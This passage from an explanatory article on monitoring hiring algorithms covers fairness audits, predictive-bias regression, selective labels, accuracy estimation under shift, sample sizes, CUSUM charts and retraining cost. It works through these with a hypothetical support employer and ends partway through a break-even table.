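An auditor who compared error rates would conclude that the model overlooks capable people in Group B, while one who compared how often those who passed went on to succeed might conclude that the employer holds Group B to a lower standard. Jung and colleagues describe the second mistake in lending, where a bank can apply one rule to everybody and still see different repayment rates because each group has a different mix of low-risk and high-risk borrowers.

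Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out when an adjustment can explain such differences. For a model that doesn't use group membership, adjusting for the applicants' data is enough only under covariate shift, and adjusting for the outcome is enough only under label shift. If both kinds of shift have occurred, neither adjustment is enough. So the employer has to determine what kind of shift has occurred before it can interpret error rates.

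Their method is to reweight the whole population to resemble one group and see whether the difference remains. If the support employer reweights all its applicants so that nine-tenths are beginners, the model passes 56% of those who would succeed, the same as in Group B, so applicants' level explains the whole difference. When Pfohl and colleagues applied the method to US census data, the recorded characteristics explained much of the difference between racial groups for a model that predicted income, but generally not for one that predicted enrolment in public health insurance.

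Passing this check is only weak evidence that the model is good, because under covariate shift even a very poor model will pass if it doesn't use group membership. The check also needs overlap between the groups. Group B now has only 60 experienced applicants, and if it had none, the data couldn't show how the model treats experienced people from Group B.

### The regression test for predictive bias

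Pfohl and colleagues also consider adjusting for the score itself, which means asking whether people with the same score do equally well whatever their group. This is the question of predictive bias, and personnel psychologists have tested for it since the 1960s. The usual test fits one regression to everyone with a known outcome:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 SG + e$$

Here $Y$ is the rating, $S$ is the score, $G$ is 1 for members of Group B and 0 for members of Group A, and $e$ is the prediction error. If $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ are both zero, one line fits both groups. A nonzero $\beta_2$ means the lines start at different heights (an intercept difference), and a nonzero $\beta_3$ means they rise at different rates (a slope difference).

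Suppose the fitted values are 1, 0.04, −0.3 and 0.005. At score $S$, Group B's predicted rating then differs from Group A's by −0.3 + 0.005$S$. If the employer predicts everyone's rating from Group A's line, it overestimates members of Group B who score 40 by 0.1 rating points, is right about those who score 60, and underestimates those who score 80 by 0.1. These errors could easily cancel out in an average over all scores, even though the employer would be undervaluing Group B's highest-scoring applicants. Aguinis and Smith (2007), in *Understanding the Impact of Test Validity and Bias on Selection Errors*, use the term "bias-based selection errors" for the mistakes an employer makes by treating such a test as unbiased.

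Mattern and Patterson (2013), in *Test of Slope and Intercept Bias in College Admissions*, report that studies of cognitive tests have traditionally found no slope differences and small intercept differences, typically in the minority group's favour, meaning that the tests predict slightly better performance than members of the group achieve. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010), in *Revival of test bias research in preemployment testing*, challenged these findings with a very large simulation. They found that the regression test is likely to miss real slope differences and to report intercept differences in the minority group's favour that may not exist.

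The argument continued in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, where Aguinis and Culpepper analysed college records in 247 samples of Black and White students and 264 of Latino and White students. In every sample, a model with both intercept and slope differences fitted best. This is evidence that the differences exist, but it doesn't show how large they are, and the records covered college grades rather than job ratings. According to Aguinis and Culpepper, Dahlke and Sackett (2022) had concluded in *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors* that the bias is small and consists of over-prediction for under-represented groups.

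Research on Hispanic workers shows how easily the direction can flip. A 2020 meta-analysis by Berry and colleagues found that cognitive tests under-predict their job performance by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Sackett, Zhang and Berry (2021), in *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection*, found over-prediction of 0.04 to 0.20 instead. The calculation needs the gap between the groups in test scores ($d_x$), the gap in performance ($d_y$) and the validity coefficient. If the lines have the same slope, the test over-predicts by

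$$d_y - r\,d_x$$

With a score gap of 0.76 and a validity of 0.25, the test predicts a performance gap of 0.19. It would over-predict by 0.11 if the actual gap were 0.30, and under-predict by 0.09 if the actual gap were 0.10. The earlier analysis took the score gap, validity and performance gap from separate averages, while the later one used 119 studies that each supplied all three. The later approach is safer because its score gaps and performance gaps come from the same workplaces. The two analyses also corrected differently for range restriction, and how to correct for it is still disputed.

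Bias in the regression doesn't have to come from what the test measures. Aguinis and Culpepper show that the slope for group $g$ is

$$b_g = \beta_g\,\rho_g + \nu_g$$

where $\beta_g$ is the effect of the true trait, $\rho_g$ is the reliability of the score (the share of its variance that isn't measurement error), and $\nu_g$ comes from missing predictors that are correlated with the trait. If a point of true listening skill adds 0.05 to the rating in both groups, but the score's reliability is 0.8 in Group A and 0.6 in Group B, the slopes will be 0.04 and 0.03. Measurement error can also produce the traditional finding by itself. With a reliability of 0.8 in both groups and average scores of 60 and 50, Group B's line lies 0.1 rating points lower, although listening skill has the same effect on everyone. Employers that use the score really will overestimate Group B by that much, and a more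 reliable test would reduce the error.

Omitting a predictor can distort the test's result even more. At the support employer, 36% of Group A's passing applicants are beginners, compared with 84% of Group B's. Suppose beginners get ratings 0.3 points lower than experienced hires with the same score, because after six months they are still learning. If the hires have the same mix as the passing applicants at every score, Group B's line will be about 0.14 points below Group A's, whereas the two lines would have coincided at launch. An analyst would report new predictive bias in Group B's favour, although the gap comes only from Group B's larger share of beginners.

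Sackett, Laczo and Lippe (2003), in *Differential prediction and the use of multiple predictors*, measured how often adding an omitted predictor changes the conclusion about bias. They used US Army data to test personality measures for racial bias in 79 combinations of predictor and outcome. With the usual regression, they found intercept bias in 45 combinations and slope bias in 7. Adding a measure of general ability changed the conclusion about the intercept in 32 combinations and about the slope in 3.

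Whether to add the missing predictor to the regression depends on how the employer makes its decisions. If it selects on personality and ability together, it should test the combination. If it uses the personality score alone, the bias affects its decisions whatever the cause, and adding ability to the regression helps explain the bias but doesn't remove it.

The employer can use the same regression to compare applicants by previous occupation, setting $G$ to 1 for former shop assistants and 0 for former telephone agents. If the score predicts ratings well for the agents but hardly at all for the shop assistants, the employer has found a problem that comparing only demographic groups would miss. This comparison would need far more hires than one position provides.

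### What monitoring should compare

An employer should also compare each position with its own past. This holds the job roughly constant and shows when a gap opened, which a single audit can't do. But the employer has to choose the earlier period before looking at the results. If it picks out the worst of its 50 positions this quarter, that position will usually improve next quarter even if the employer does nothing, because its poor result was partly bad luck.

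The comparisons below answer different questions, and most of them need data that the employer must start storing at launch.

| Comparison | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Today's applicant pool with the baseline | Which groups, levels and occupations have grown or shrunk, and how far the new mix alone would move pass rates | Whether the score still predicts performance, or whether unrecorded characteristics have changed |
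| Each position with itself earlier | When a gap opened, and whether it is confined to one job | Whether the applicants, the model or the pass mark caused it |
| Groups within the same qualification level | Whether a gap remains among people with the same recorded qualification | Whether that qualification matters for the job, or reflects earlier discrimination |
| Score against outcome, by group and occupation | Whether the same score goes with the same performance among those hired | How rejected applicants would have performed, or whether a missing predictor explains a difference |
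| Old model with new model on the same stored applicants | Whether the scoring has changed, and for whom | Which model is more accurate, or how either treats kinds of applicant who are not in the store |

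## What can be known when outcomes come late and only for people hired

Suppose the support employer hires 40 of the 540 beginners from Group B who now apply each quarter, and six months later 24 of the 40 are doing well. Nobody knows how the other 500 applicants would have done. The ratings are therefore compatible with any share of capable applicants from 4%, if none of those 500 could do the job, to 97%, if all of them could.

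Statisticians call this the selective labels problem because earlier hiring decisions determine which outcomes ("labels") can be recorded. It is most serious for groups that have only recently started to apply and that the model mostly rejects. If 50 former warehouse workers apply each quarter and the employer hires one, after two years it will have performance ratings for eight of them and none for the other 392.

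A model can even look perfect when outcomes are known only for the people it accepts. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model accepts only people with one characteristic, and all of them succeed. The accepted cases contain no mistakes to learn from, and a model trained only on them can end up arbitrarily far from the right one.

Fairness comparisons based on outcomes have the same weakness. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a disparity measured among accepted people leaves out any disparity among the rejected. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that testing lending models on approved applicants has systematically misrepresented how accurate and fair the models are for all applicants.

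When the evidence supports only a range, Mukundan and colleagues would ask whether the decision is justified at every value in it. The decision can't be justified at every value from 4% to 97%, so the employer needs more evidence or an assumption that narrows the range.

### Learning about rejected applicants

The most direct remedy is to hire some people from below the pass mark. The German lender Kreditech did something similar when it gave 1,967 small loans without scoring the borrowers. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that these borrowers defaulted 1.7 times as often as borrowers accepted in the usual way. Kreditech normally accepted about 69% of applicants. If the 1,967 were typical applicants, those it would have rejected defaulted about 3.2 times as often as those it would have accepted, so its score helped separate riskier applicants from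 safer ones.

Based on the figures in the previous section, 71% of the support employer's passing applicants would succeed, compared with 41% of rejected ones. If the employer gave ten of its 100 places each quarter to randomly chosen rejected applicants, it would make about three fewer good hires a quarter. After two years it would have hired 80 rejected applicants, enough to estimate their success rate to within about 11 percentage points. Only about three of the 80 would be experienced members of Group B, so the employer would have to deliberately select more of them to learn much about that group. The choice within each category still has to be random, because if managers pick the rejected applicants they like best, the results will overstate how well the rest would do.

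Lenders more often use reject inference, estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved from accepted applicants with similar data. This assumes that two people with the same record have the same prospects even though the lender accepted one and rejected the other. That assumption is doubtful in hiring, because a low-scoring applicant who still got the job probably impressed somebody at interview, and the model's data doesn't include that. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites a 2004 study by Crook and Banasik that tested the assumption in consumer credit and found that it held only under narrow conditions.

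*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) also found that reject inference had only modest potential to improve credit models. Correcting a model's evaluation for the missing applicants was more useful. Using the corrected evaluation to decide what share of applicants to accept raised estimated profit by about 8%. This is encouraging for monitoring, which depends on evaluation, but lenders have far more outcomes than most employers.

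When some recruiters are stricter than others, their hiring results can show how some rejected applicants would have done, without a deliberate experiment. Suppose two recruiters each get 1,000 applicants, assigned by chance. The strict recruiter hires 100, of whom 75 succeed, and the lenient one hires 150, of whom 105 succeed. If the lenient recruiter hires everyone the strict one would have, the extra 50 hires include 30 successes, so the strict recruiter has been turning away people with a 60% chance of doing well. This comparison can't show how applicants whom both would reject would have done, and it fails if the two recruiters look for different things. It also can't be made when software applies a single pass mark to everyone, because strictness no longer varies.

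Expert judgement can also substitute for outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses it for patients whose recovery nobody could observe because of an earlier treatment decision. An employer could ask skilled interviewers to assess a random sample of rejected applicants. This would take days, but the interviewers might have the same biases as the model, especially if it was trained on ratings by people like them.

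Early results, such as a test at the end of training, shorten the wait but still exist only for people hired. They are also easy to over-interpret. Suppose scores correlate 0.4 with training results, and training results correlate 0.5 with later ratings. Multiplying the two gives the score's validity, 0.2, only if the score has no connection with ratings except through what the training test measures. Without that assumption, the validity could be anything from −0.59 to 0.99.

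Retention data can also mislead because short stays are known before long ones. Three months after a round of hiring, the only people whose length of stay is known are those who have already left. The employer should compare each quarter's hires at the same point after hiring, for example by the share who have left by day 90.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence or old outcomes

A model that gives each applicant a probability of success also implies how often its own predictions will be right. If it gives someone a 70% chance and predicts success, it should be right 70% of the time. With probabilities $p_i$ for $n$ applicants, its expected accuracy is

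$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(p_i,\;1-p_i)$$

In the earlier example, 70% of applicants with a well-written answer succeed, and 45% of the others do. The model predicts success for good writers and failure for the rest. If half the applicants write well, its estimated accuracy is 62.5%. If a new job board then attracts better writers and the share of well-written answers rises to 90%, the estimate rises to 68.5%. The new estimate is correct because the success rates of the two groups haven't changed.

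Now suppose the share rises to 90% because applicants are using chatbots, and good answers lead to success only 55% of the time, the same rate as poor ones. The model's actual accuracy falls to 54%, but the estimate still rises to 68.5%. The applications look the same either way, so no calculation based on them alone could distinguish the two cases.

The other main method is to reweight old outcomes. Beginners have gone from 50% to 74% of the support employer's applicants, so the method counts each old result for a beginner 1.48 times (0.74/0.50) and each old result for an experienced applicant 0.52 times (0.26/0.50). The reweighted error rate estimates the error rate for today's applicants. Like the confidence estimate, it assumes covariate shift.

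Both methods work reasonably well when that assumption holds. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, tested them on 959 combinations of model and US census data. They trained each model on 2015 data, used 2016 outcomes to fit the estimators, and then estimated accuracy in batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. They measured errors in units of the chance variation in a batch, so even a perfectly stable model would average an error of about 0.8.

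| Method | Average error in estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Assume accuracy has not changed | 1.62 |
| Adjusted confidence | 1.08 |
| Reweighted old outcomes | 1.04 |
| Confidence adjusted with reweighted outcomes | 0.97 |

The best method removed roughly four-fifths of the error beyond what chance would produce, but two of the others did worse than assuming no change. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) found that, on synthetic data, a simple average of the model's confidence often beat more complex estimators, though the ranking depended heavily on the case. An employer should therefore test an estimator on past periods with known outcomes before relying on it. Białek and colleagues also had outcomes for everyone in the 2016 data, but no employer has outcomes for all its applicants.

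Reweighting can make an estimate worse if the recorded data have changed but the people haven't. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) estimated the F1 score of a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of leavers the model catches with how often its warnings are right. When they increased the share of inactive users, reweighting misjudged the score by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. They then simulated a fault that recorded zero activity for a random half of users. Reweighting treated those users as truly inactive, and its error was 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change.

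The hiring equivalent would be CV software that starts recording zero years of experience for people who have plenty. Leest and colleagues suggest reproducing a known fault in old data for which outcomes are known. The support employer could set the recorded experience of half its past hires to zero, score them again and see how much accuracy the model loses.

Concept shift can escape these checks entirely. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) monitored a fraud model on 590,540 online transactions by tracking changes in its inputs, scores and confidence. Adding noise to three inputs set off the monitor in every 30-day window. Solozobov then kept the inputs the same and relabelled fraudulent transactions as legitimate until the recorded fraud rate was 0.2%. None of the indicators changed, because none of them used the labels.

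An employer can sometimes estimate the size of a label shift without new outcomes, as *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes. Since 70% of people who would succeed pass the earlier listening test, and 30% of those who wouldn't, a pass rate of $s$ implies a success rate of

$$\pi = \frac{s-0.30}{0.70-0.30}$$

If capable and incapable applicants each still pass at their old rates, a rise in the overall pass rate from 46% to 54% means the share of capable applicants has risen from 40% to 60%. But the overall rate would also rise if someone posted the answers online. To rule that out, the employer needs enough job outcomes to check that each group's pass rate hasn't changed.

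### Correcting for missing outcomes and new applicants together

The reweighting above uses old outcomes as if the employer had them for everybody. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for the missing outcomes as well. If $L$ is the error in one prediction, $D$ is 1 for people hired and 0 for everyone else, and $h(x)$ is the chance that an old applicant with data $x$ was hired, the average error among new applicants is

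$$E_{\text{old}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\cdot\frac{D}{h(x)}\cdot L\right]$$

Suppose that at launch the support employer hired 25 of its 500 beginner applicants and 75 of its 500 experienced applicants, and the model was wrong about 40% of the beginners hired and 20% of the experienced hires. Its error rate among all 100 hires was 25%. Each hired beginner represents 20 beginners who applied at launch, and beginners are now more common, so a beginner's result counts about 8.5 times as much as an experienced hire's. The estimated error rate for today's applicants is therefore 35%, but the 25 hired beginners account for about three-quarters of the weight in that estimate.

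The formula requires that hiring depended only on recorded data, that the shift is covariate shift, that every kind of applicant had some chance of being hired, and that the new applicants aren't too different from the old ones. A strict pass mark breaks the third condition because $h(x)$ is zero below it. Interviews usually break the first condition. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reports only a range of possible results when decision-makers know things that aren't in the records.

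Ulichney and Coston tested their method on intensive-care records with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true outcomes. At the three hospitals whose patients differed from the original ones, the method had less bias than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems. When they added either a hidden influence on selection or concept shift, every method became increasingly biased. A support employer that uses the method should therefore record interview marks, so that fewer of the influences on its selection are hidden.

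### How many applicants and hires a comparison needs

Even complete data may not be enough to detect a change. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that a test at the 5% level would find a real difference of the stated size four times out of five. To compare pass rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For pass rates of 58% and 46%, which give an impact ratio just under four-fifths, this is about 270 applicants per group, or 290 with a common correction for the fact that people come in whole numbers. The corresponding formula for two validity coefficients is

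$$n = 3+\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{(\operatorname{artanh} r_1-\operatorname{artanh} r_2)^2}$$

where artanh is a function that makes the chance variation about the same for every correlation. Telling 0.30 from 0.20 takes about 1,400 hires in each period.

| Difference to detect | People needed | Time at the support employer |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rates of 58% and 46% | 270 to 290 applicants per group | One quarter |
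| Success among hires falls from 70% to 60% | 360 hires in each period | Almost a year for each period |
| Validity coefficient falls from 0.30 to 0.20 | 1,400 hires in each period | Three and a half years for each period |
| Capable applicants pass at 68% in one group and 56% in the other | 260 capable applicants per group, including rejected ones | Ordinary hiring never supplies the data |

The employer would need seven years of hiring to confirm the fall in validity, plus six months for the last ratings, and the job would probably have changed by then. This assumes that 0.30 and 0.20 are the correlations among people hired. If they are the correlations among all applicants, and the employer hires strictly from the top, range restriction raises the number of hires needed in each period to about 7,700. A fall in the success rate of hires is much easier to detect, but a change in the mix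 of applicants can also cause such a fall.

A small employer that gets 85 applicants a year from Group A and 15 from Group B needs more than ten years of data to confirm a gap between pass rates of 58% and 46%. With one year's data, Group B's pass rate would have to be about 21% for the test to have 80% power. The vendor Eightfold uses Fisher's exact test for small samples, according to its *Responsible AI*. Fisher's test calculates the probability of each possible split exactly, which avoids an approximation that is poor with few people, but it can't make up for having too little data.

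Eightfold also compares groups' average scores, which makes better use of a small sample. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, pass rates of 58% and 46% correspond to an average gap of 0.30 standard deviations. About 170 applicants per group are enough to detect that gap. But the averages can match while the pass rates differ, for example if one group's scores are more spread out.

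Employers can easily mistake a lack of evidence of bias for evidence of fairness when a group is rare. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, audited models for 16 diseases on synthetic patients. The gap in error rates between age groups averaged 0.11 and was not statistically significant for any disease, but the audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.33 or more. They recommend reporting the smallest detectable gap beside every result. For rare groups in an employer's data, that gap would often be very large.

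Pooling similar jobs helps if the employer calculates the gap within each job and then averages the gaps. Five support positions, each with 60 applicants per group, would together provide 300 per group. Averaging the within-job gaps avoids the false gaps that arise when groups apply for different jobs, but a large gap in one position can still be missed in the average.

A compromise is to pull each position's result towards the average, and further when the position has few applicants. Suppose one position has a gap of 20 percentage points with a standard error of 9. The average gap is 5 points, and true gaps vary between positions with a standard deviation of 6. The position's own result gets a weight of 36/(36 + 81), or 0.31, and the combined estimate is about 10 points. This will usually be closer to the true gap than 20 points, but it will be too low if the position's gap really is unusually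 large.

Pooling outcomes is harder than pooling pass rates because supervisors differ in leniency. Employers that combine their data should calculate the validity coefficient within each workplace before averaging, and check that "good performance" means roughly the same thing in all of them.

### Cumulative-sum charts

An employer that runs a test at the 5% level every quarter has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in three years, even if nothing changes. In the simulations in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023), repeated testing without correction also produced too many false alarms. Methods based on a cumulative sum (CUSUM) did best when the goal was to detect any change, while others were more reliable when the goal was to detect only changes above a set size.

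A CUSUM chart adds up small deviations that would be unconvincing one at a time. If $S_t$ is this quarter's gap, $\mu_0$ the usual gap and $\kappa$ an allowance for unimportant variation, the running total is

$$C_t = \max\left(0,\;C_{t-1}+S_t-\mu_0-\kappa\right)$$

and the alarm sounds when $C_t$ reaches a chosen line $h$. At the support employer, beginners from both groups have usually passed at the same rate, so $\mu_0$ is zero. Suppose $\kappa$ is 2 percentage points and $h$ is 8, and Group B's beginners fall behind by 1, −1, 4, 5, 3 and 5 points in successive quarters. The total goes 0, 0, 2, 5, 6, 9, and the alarm sounds in the sixth quarter. None of those gaps is significant by itself, since it would take about 8 points in one quarter.

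Raising the line reduces false alarms but delays real ones. Chance moves this gap by about 4 points a quarter. With the line at 8, the employer can expect a false alarm about once in 39 quarters and would detect a lasting gap of 5 points in a little over three. With the line at 16, false alarms come about once in 340 quarters, but detecting the same gap takes six. For a single chart, the lower line is better. An employer with 50 such charts, one for each position, would get more than one false alarm a quarter at the lower line and might prefer the higher one.

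Roy and colleagues used CUSUM charts to monitor gaps in error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes. They simulated three cohorts for each of 16 diseases, in windows of 1,200 patients. From window 20 onward, they made the models miss more cases in the disadvantaged group. They set the alarm threshold at multiples of the normal variation in each cohort's gap.

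| Alarm line | Real changes detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Windows per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 10 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 21 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 52 |

At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one set of simulated cohorts and seven of the eight missed changes came from another, while the disease made little difference. An alarm threshold that suits one population can therefore be wrong for the next, and an employer whose applicants have changed should reset it using recent data. The patients were synthetic, so the detection rates don't apply to hiring.

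The delay would also be much longer in hiring. Roy and colleagues had an outcome for every patient, whereas the support employer needs three years to collect 1,200 rated hires, so an average delay of 2.5 windows would be seven and a half years. For most employers, CUSUM charts are practical for pass rates and early departures, but not for error rates.

### Missing and inferred group membership

Comparing groups requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. In the pymetrics records, 60% of applicants have no race recorded, and 52% have no gender. Many may never have been asked, because employers decide whether pymetrics can collect this information, according to Bommasani and colleagues. They expect their results to understate total adverse impact, partly because they could not count affected applicants with no recorded race.

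Missing data also matter because the mix of applicants who state their group can change. At the support employer, 258 of Group B's 600 applicants pass. If half of those who pass and half of those who fail state their group, the employer sees 129 passes among 300 people, which is the correct rate of 43%. Suppose a year later only 40% of those who pass state their group, perhaps because experienced applicants are warier of the question, while half of those who fail still do. The employer now sees 103 passes among 274 people, or 38%. With Group A steady at 55%, the impact ratio appears to fall from 0.78 to 0.68, although every applicant's result is the same as before.

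More disclosure can be just as misleading. If the share of Group B who state their group rises from 30% to 60%, the recorded number doubles and a stability index will show a large shift in the applicant pool, even if the pool hasn't changed. The employer should therefore track the disclosure rate for each position, along with the pass rate of people who don't disclose. The employer knows that pass rate exactly, and if it changes suddenly when a new gap appears, this suggests that different people are disclosing. Changes to the question's wording or its place on the form are also worth logging, because they can affect who discloses.

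Some analysts fill the gaps by inferring group membership from names or addresses. Bommasani and colleagues did not, and had no names to work with. Inference errors mix the groups together and so usually shrink the measured gap. If $q_B$ is the true share of Group B among people labelled B, and $q_A$ is its share among people labelled A, then

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap}\times(q_B-q_A)$$

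provided that people with the wrong label pass at the same rate as the rest of their group.

Suppose the method labels 80% of each group correctly. Among today's 400 applicants from Group A and 600 from Group B, it labels 560 people as B, 480 of them correctly. If the true gap in pass rates is 12 percentage points and the true impact ratio is 0.78, the measured gap is 7 points and the measured ratio is 0.86. The employer would wrongly conclude that its impact ratio was above the four-fifths line.

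The accuracy of the labels also depends on the size of each group. At launch, with 800 applicants from Group A and 200 from Group B, the same method would have labelled 320 people as B, only half of them correctly. A true gap of 12 points would then have been measured as 5. As Group B grew, the measured gap would have risen from 5 to 7 points even if the model had treated everyone the same way as before.

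## When retraining is worth its cost

Suppose the support employer is fairly sure, despite these measurement problems, that its model makes more mistakes than it did at launch. It could try to fix this by retraining the model on more recent hires. Retraining costs money whether or not the new model is better, so the employer needs a policy for deciding when to do it.

A fixed schedule, such as retraining every January, is easy to budget for and doesn't depend on detecting changes. But the employer will sometimes retrain when nothing has changed, and if something changes in February, the employer will keep using a bad model for eleven months.

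Retraining after every drift alarm can be quicker, but the alarm doesn't measure the cost of retraining or whether a new model would do better. The support employer's stability index, for example, is already above the usual threshold. But if beginners and experienced applicants still succeed as often as the old model predicts, a retrained model will make much the same predictions, and the money spent on it will be wasted.

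The employer can instead retrain only when the expected saving from fewer mistakes exceeds the cost of retraining. This is the right rule in principle, but the employer has to put a price on a mistake and forecast the performance of a model it hasn't built yet.

### Putting a price on a stale model

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add the cost of retraining to the cost of errors over $T$ periods:

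$$\text{total cost} = c\,r + eN\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{m(t),\,t}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of one retraining, $r$ is the number of retrainings, $e$ is the cost of a wrong decision and $N$ is the number of decisions per period. The model in use in period $t$ dates from period $m(t)$, and $p_{m(t),t}$ is its error rate in period $t$. Dividing everything by $eN$ leaves a single ratio to set:

$$\alpha = \frac{c}{eN}$$

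If $\alpha$ is 0.4, one retraining costs as much as getting 40% of a period's decisions wrong. Regol and colleagues include computing in the retraining cost $c$, along with the time experts spend collecting data and maintaining the model. They also note that a new model usually brings extra risk.

The employer doesn't know the future error rates. An earlier method, CARA, estimates them from the old model's recent mistakes. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), who describe it in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a property firm whose customers ask only about mansions. If the price of studio apartments changes, the firm's model will be wrong about them, but retraining it would do little for these customers. CARA therefore gives more weight to mistakes on cases that resemble the ones the model now has to predict. For a new case $q$, the "staleness cost"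 is

$$\psi(q)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\text{sim}(q,x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

where $D$ is the set of recent cases with known outcomes, $\text{sim}(q,x)$ measures how closely case $x$ resembles $q$, and $\ell(x,y)$ is 1 if the model got that case wrong and 0 if it got it right.

CARA adds up this cost over all the new cases, then subtracts the same total calculated with data from when the model was trained. If more beginners apply and the model was always poor at judging them, both totals rise and the difference stays small. CARA then doesn't recommend retraining, because a new model fitted to the same relationship would be no better.

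One version of CARA retrains when the staleness cost passes a threshold, another when the accumulated staleness cost does, and a third at fixed intervals. Each uses the threshold or interval that would have had the lowest total cost on past data. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested them over a range of retraining costs. On electricity prices, the threshold version retrained 2.4 times on average, and its total cost was 8% higher than that of the best schedule in hindsight. With ADWIN, a standard drift detector, the model was retrained 20 times and the total cost was 286% higher than the best schedule's. With no retraining, it was only 17% higher. But on flight delays, the total cost with no retraining was 141% higher than the best schedule's, and the fixed-interval version did slightly better than the threshold version.

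These comparisons favour CARA because Mahadevan and Mathioudakis measured the cost of errors with CARA's own staleness formula. ADWIN's predictions were somewhat more accurate on both data sets, at 72% against CARA's 68% for electricity and 62% against 60% for flights. The electricity result is therefore better evidence that CARA avoids expensive retraining than that it keeps a model accurate.

### Forecasting the next model's errors

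Regol and colleagues forecast a model's error rate with a small linear regression. Its inputs are the period when the model was trained, the period when it will be used, the gap between them, and how far the average features of the data moved between the two latest periods. They fit the regression to the results of earlier models tested on later data. For a hiring score, the features would be those of applicants, though the paper's tests used other kinds of data.

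The regression produces a range of likely error rates for each model and period. The method uses these to estimate a range of total costs for retraining now and for keeping the old model, allowing for later retraining in both cases. It compares the 95th percentile of each range, which the actual cost should exceed only 5% of the time, and retrains if the figure for retraining now is lower. In a separate test, using the 95th percentile gave lower costs than using the median on five of six data sets.

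The main experiments used seven data sets: electricity prices, flight delays, fake reviews, game critiques, wildlife photographs and two synthetic sets. Regol and colleagues compared their method with three drift detectors, each at two sensitivity settings, and with the three versions of CARA. Over a range of values of $\alpha$, their method had the lowest total cost on six of the seven data sets. The threshold version of CARA had a slightly lower cost on flight delays. Some of the other margins were tiny, and Regol and colleagues left out CARA's subtraction step, so they did not quite test the original method.

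The electricity results show how the policies behave as the cost of retraining changes. Total cost here is the sum of eight error rates plus $\alpha$ for each retraining.

| Policy | Retrainings when $\alpha$ = 0.1 | Total cost | Retrainings when $\alpha$ = 0.9 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift alarm (ADWIN, 5% setting) | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| Fixed interval (CARA) | 1.0 | 2.54 | 1.0 | 3.34 |
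| Staleness threshold (CARA) | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0.0 | 2.78 |
| Performance forecast | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0.0 | 2.68 |

The drift alarm led to the same number of retrainings at both prices. The forecast led to more retrainings at the lower price, as it should, but still fewer than half as many as the best schedule.

Few employers could use this forecaster. The smallest of the seven data sets had 1,000 known outcomes in each period, and the main experiments used seven earlier periods to fit the regression, which is at least 7,000 outcomes. The support employer gets 100 outcomes a quarter, so it would need more than 17 years to collect that many. It can still use the cost formula with rough estimates.

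### A worked break-even

Regol and colleagues also give an upper limit on the number of retrainings worth considering. Let $L$ be the most that the error rate on the same decisions can change when the employer uses a model trained one period later. The best number of retrainings, $r^*$, then satisfies

$$r^* \le T-\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{L}}$$

The proof bounds the saving from one more retraining. An extra retraining lowers the error rate only in the periods that remain, and by at most $L$ for each period by which its data are newer. The number of remaining periods and the number of periods by which the data are newer are each at most $T-r$, where $r$ is the number of retrainings already planned, so the saving is at most $L(T-r)^2$. If that is less than $\alpha$, the extra retraining isn't worth it.

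Suppose retraining costs the support employer $200,000, a wrong decision costs it $500, and it makes 1,000 decisions a quarter. Then $\alpha$ is 200,000/500,000, or 0.4. The employer is planning eight quarters ahead and expects to gain at most one percentage point of accuracy for each newer quarter of data, so $L$ is 0.01. The limit is

$$8-\sqrt{\frac{0.4}{0.01}} \approx 1.7$$

which allows one retraining. But this doesn't mean that one retraining would pay. One point of accuracy is worth ten decisions a quarter, or $5,000, and the employer can count the savings directly:

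| Quarter of retraining | Quarters of newer data | Quarters in use | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | $40,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | $70,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | $90,000 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | $100,000 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | $100,000 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | $90,000 |
| 7 | 7 | 2 | $70,000 |
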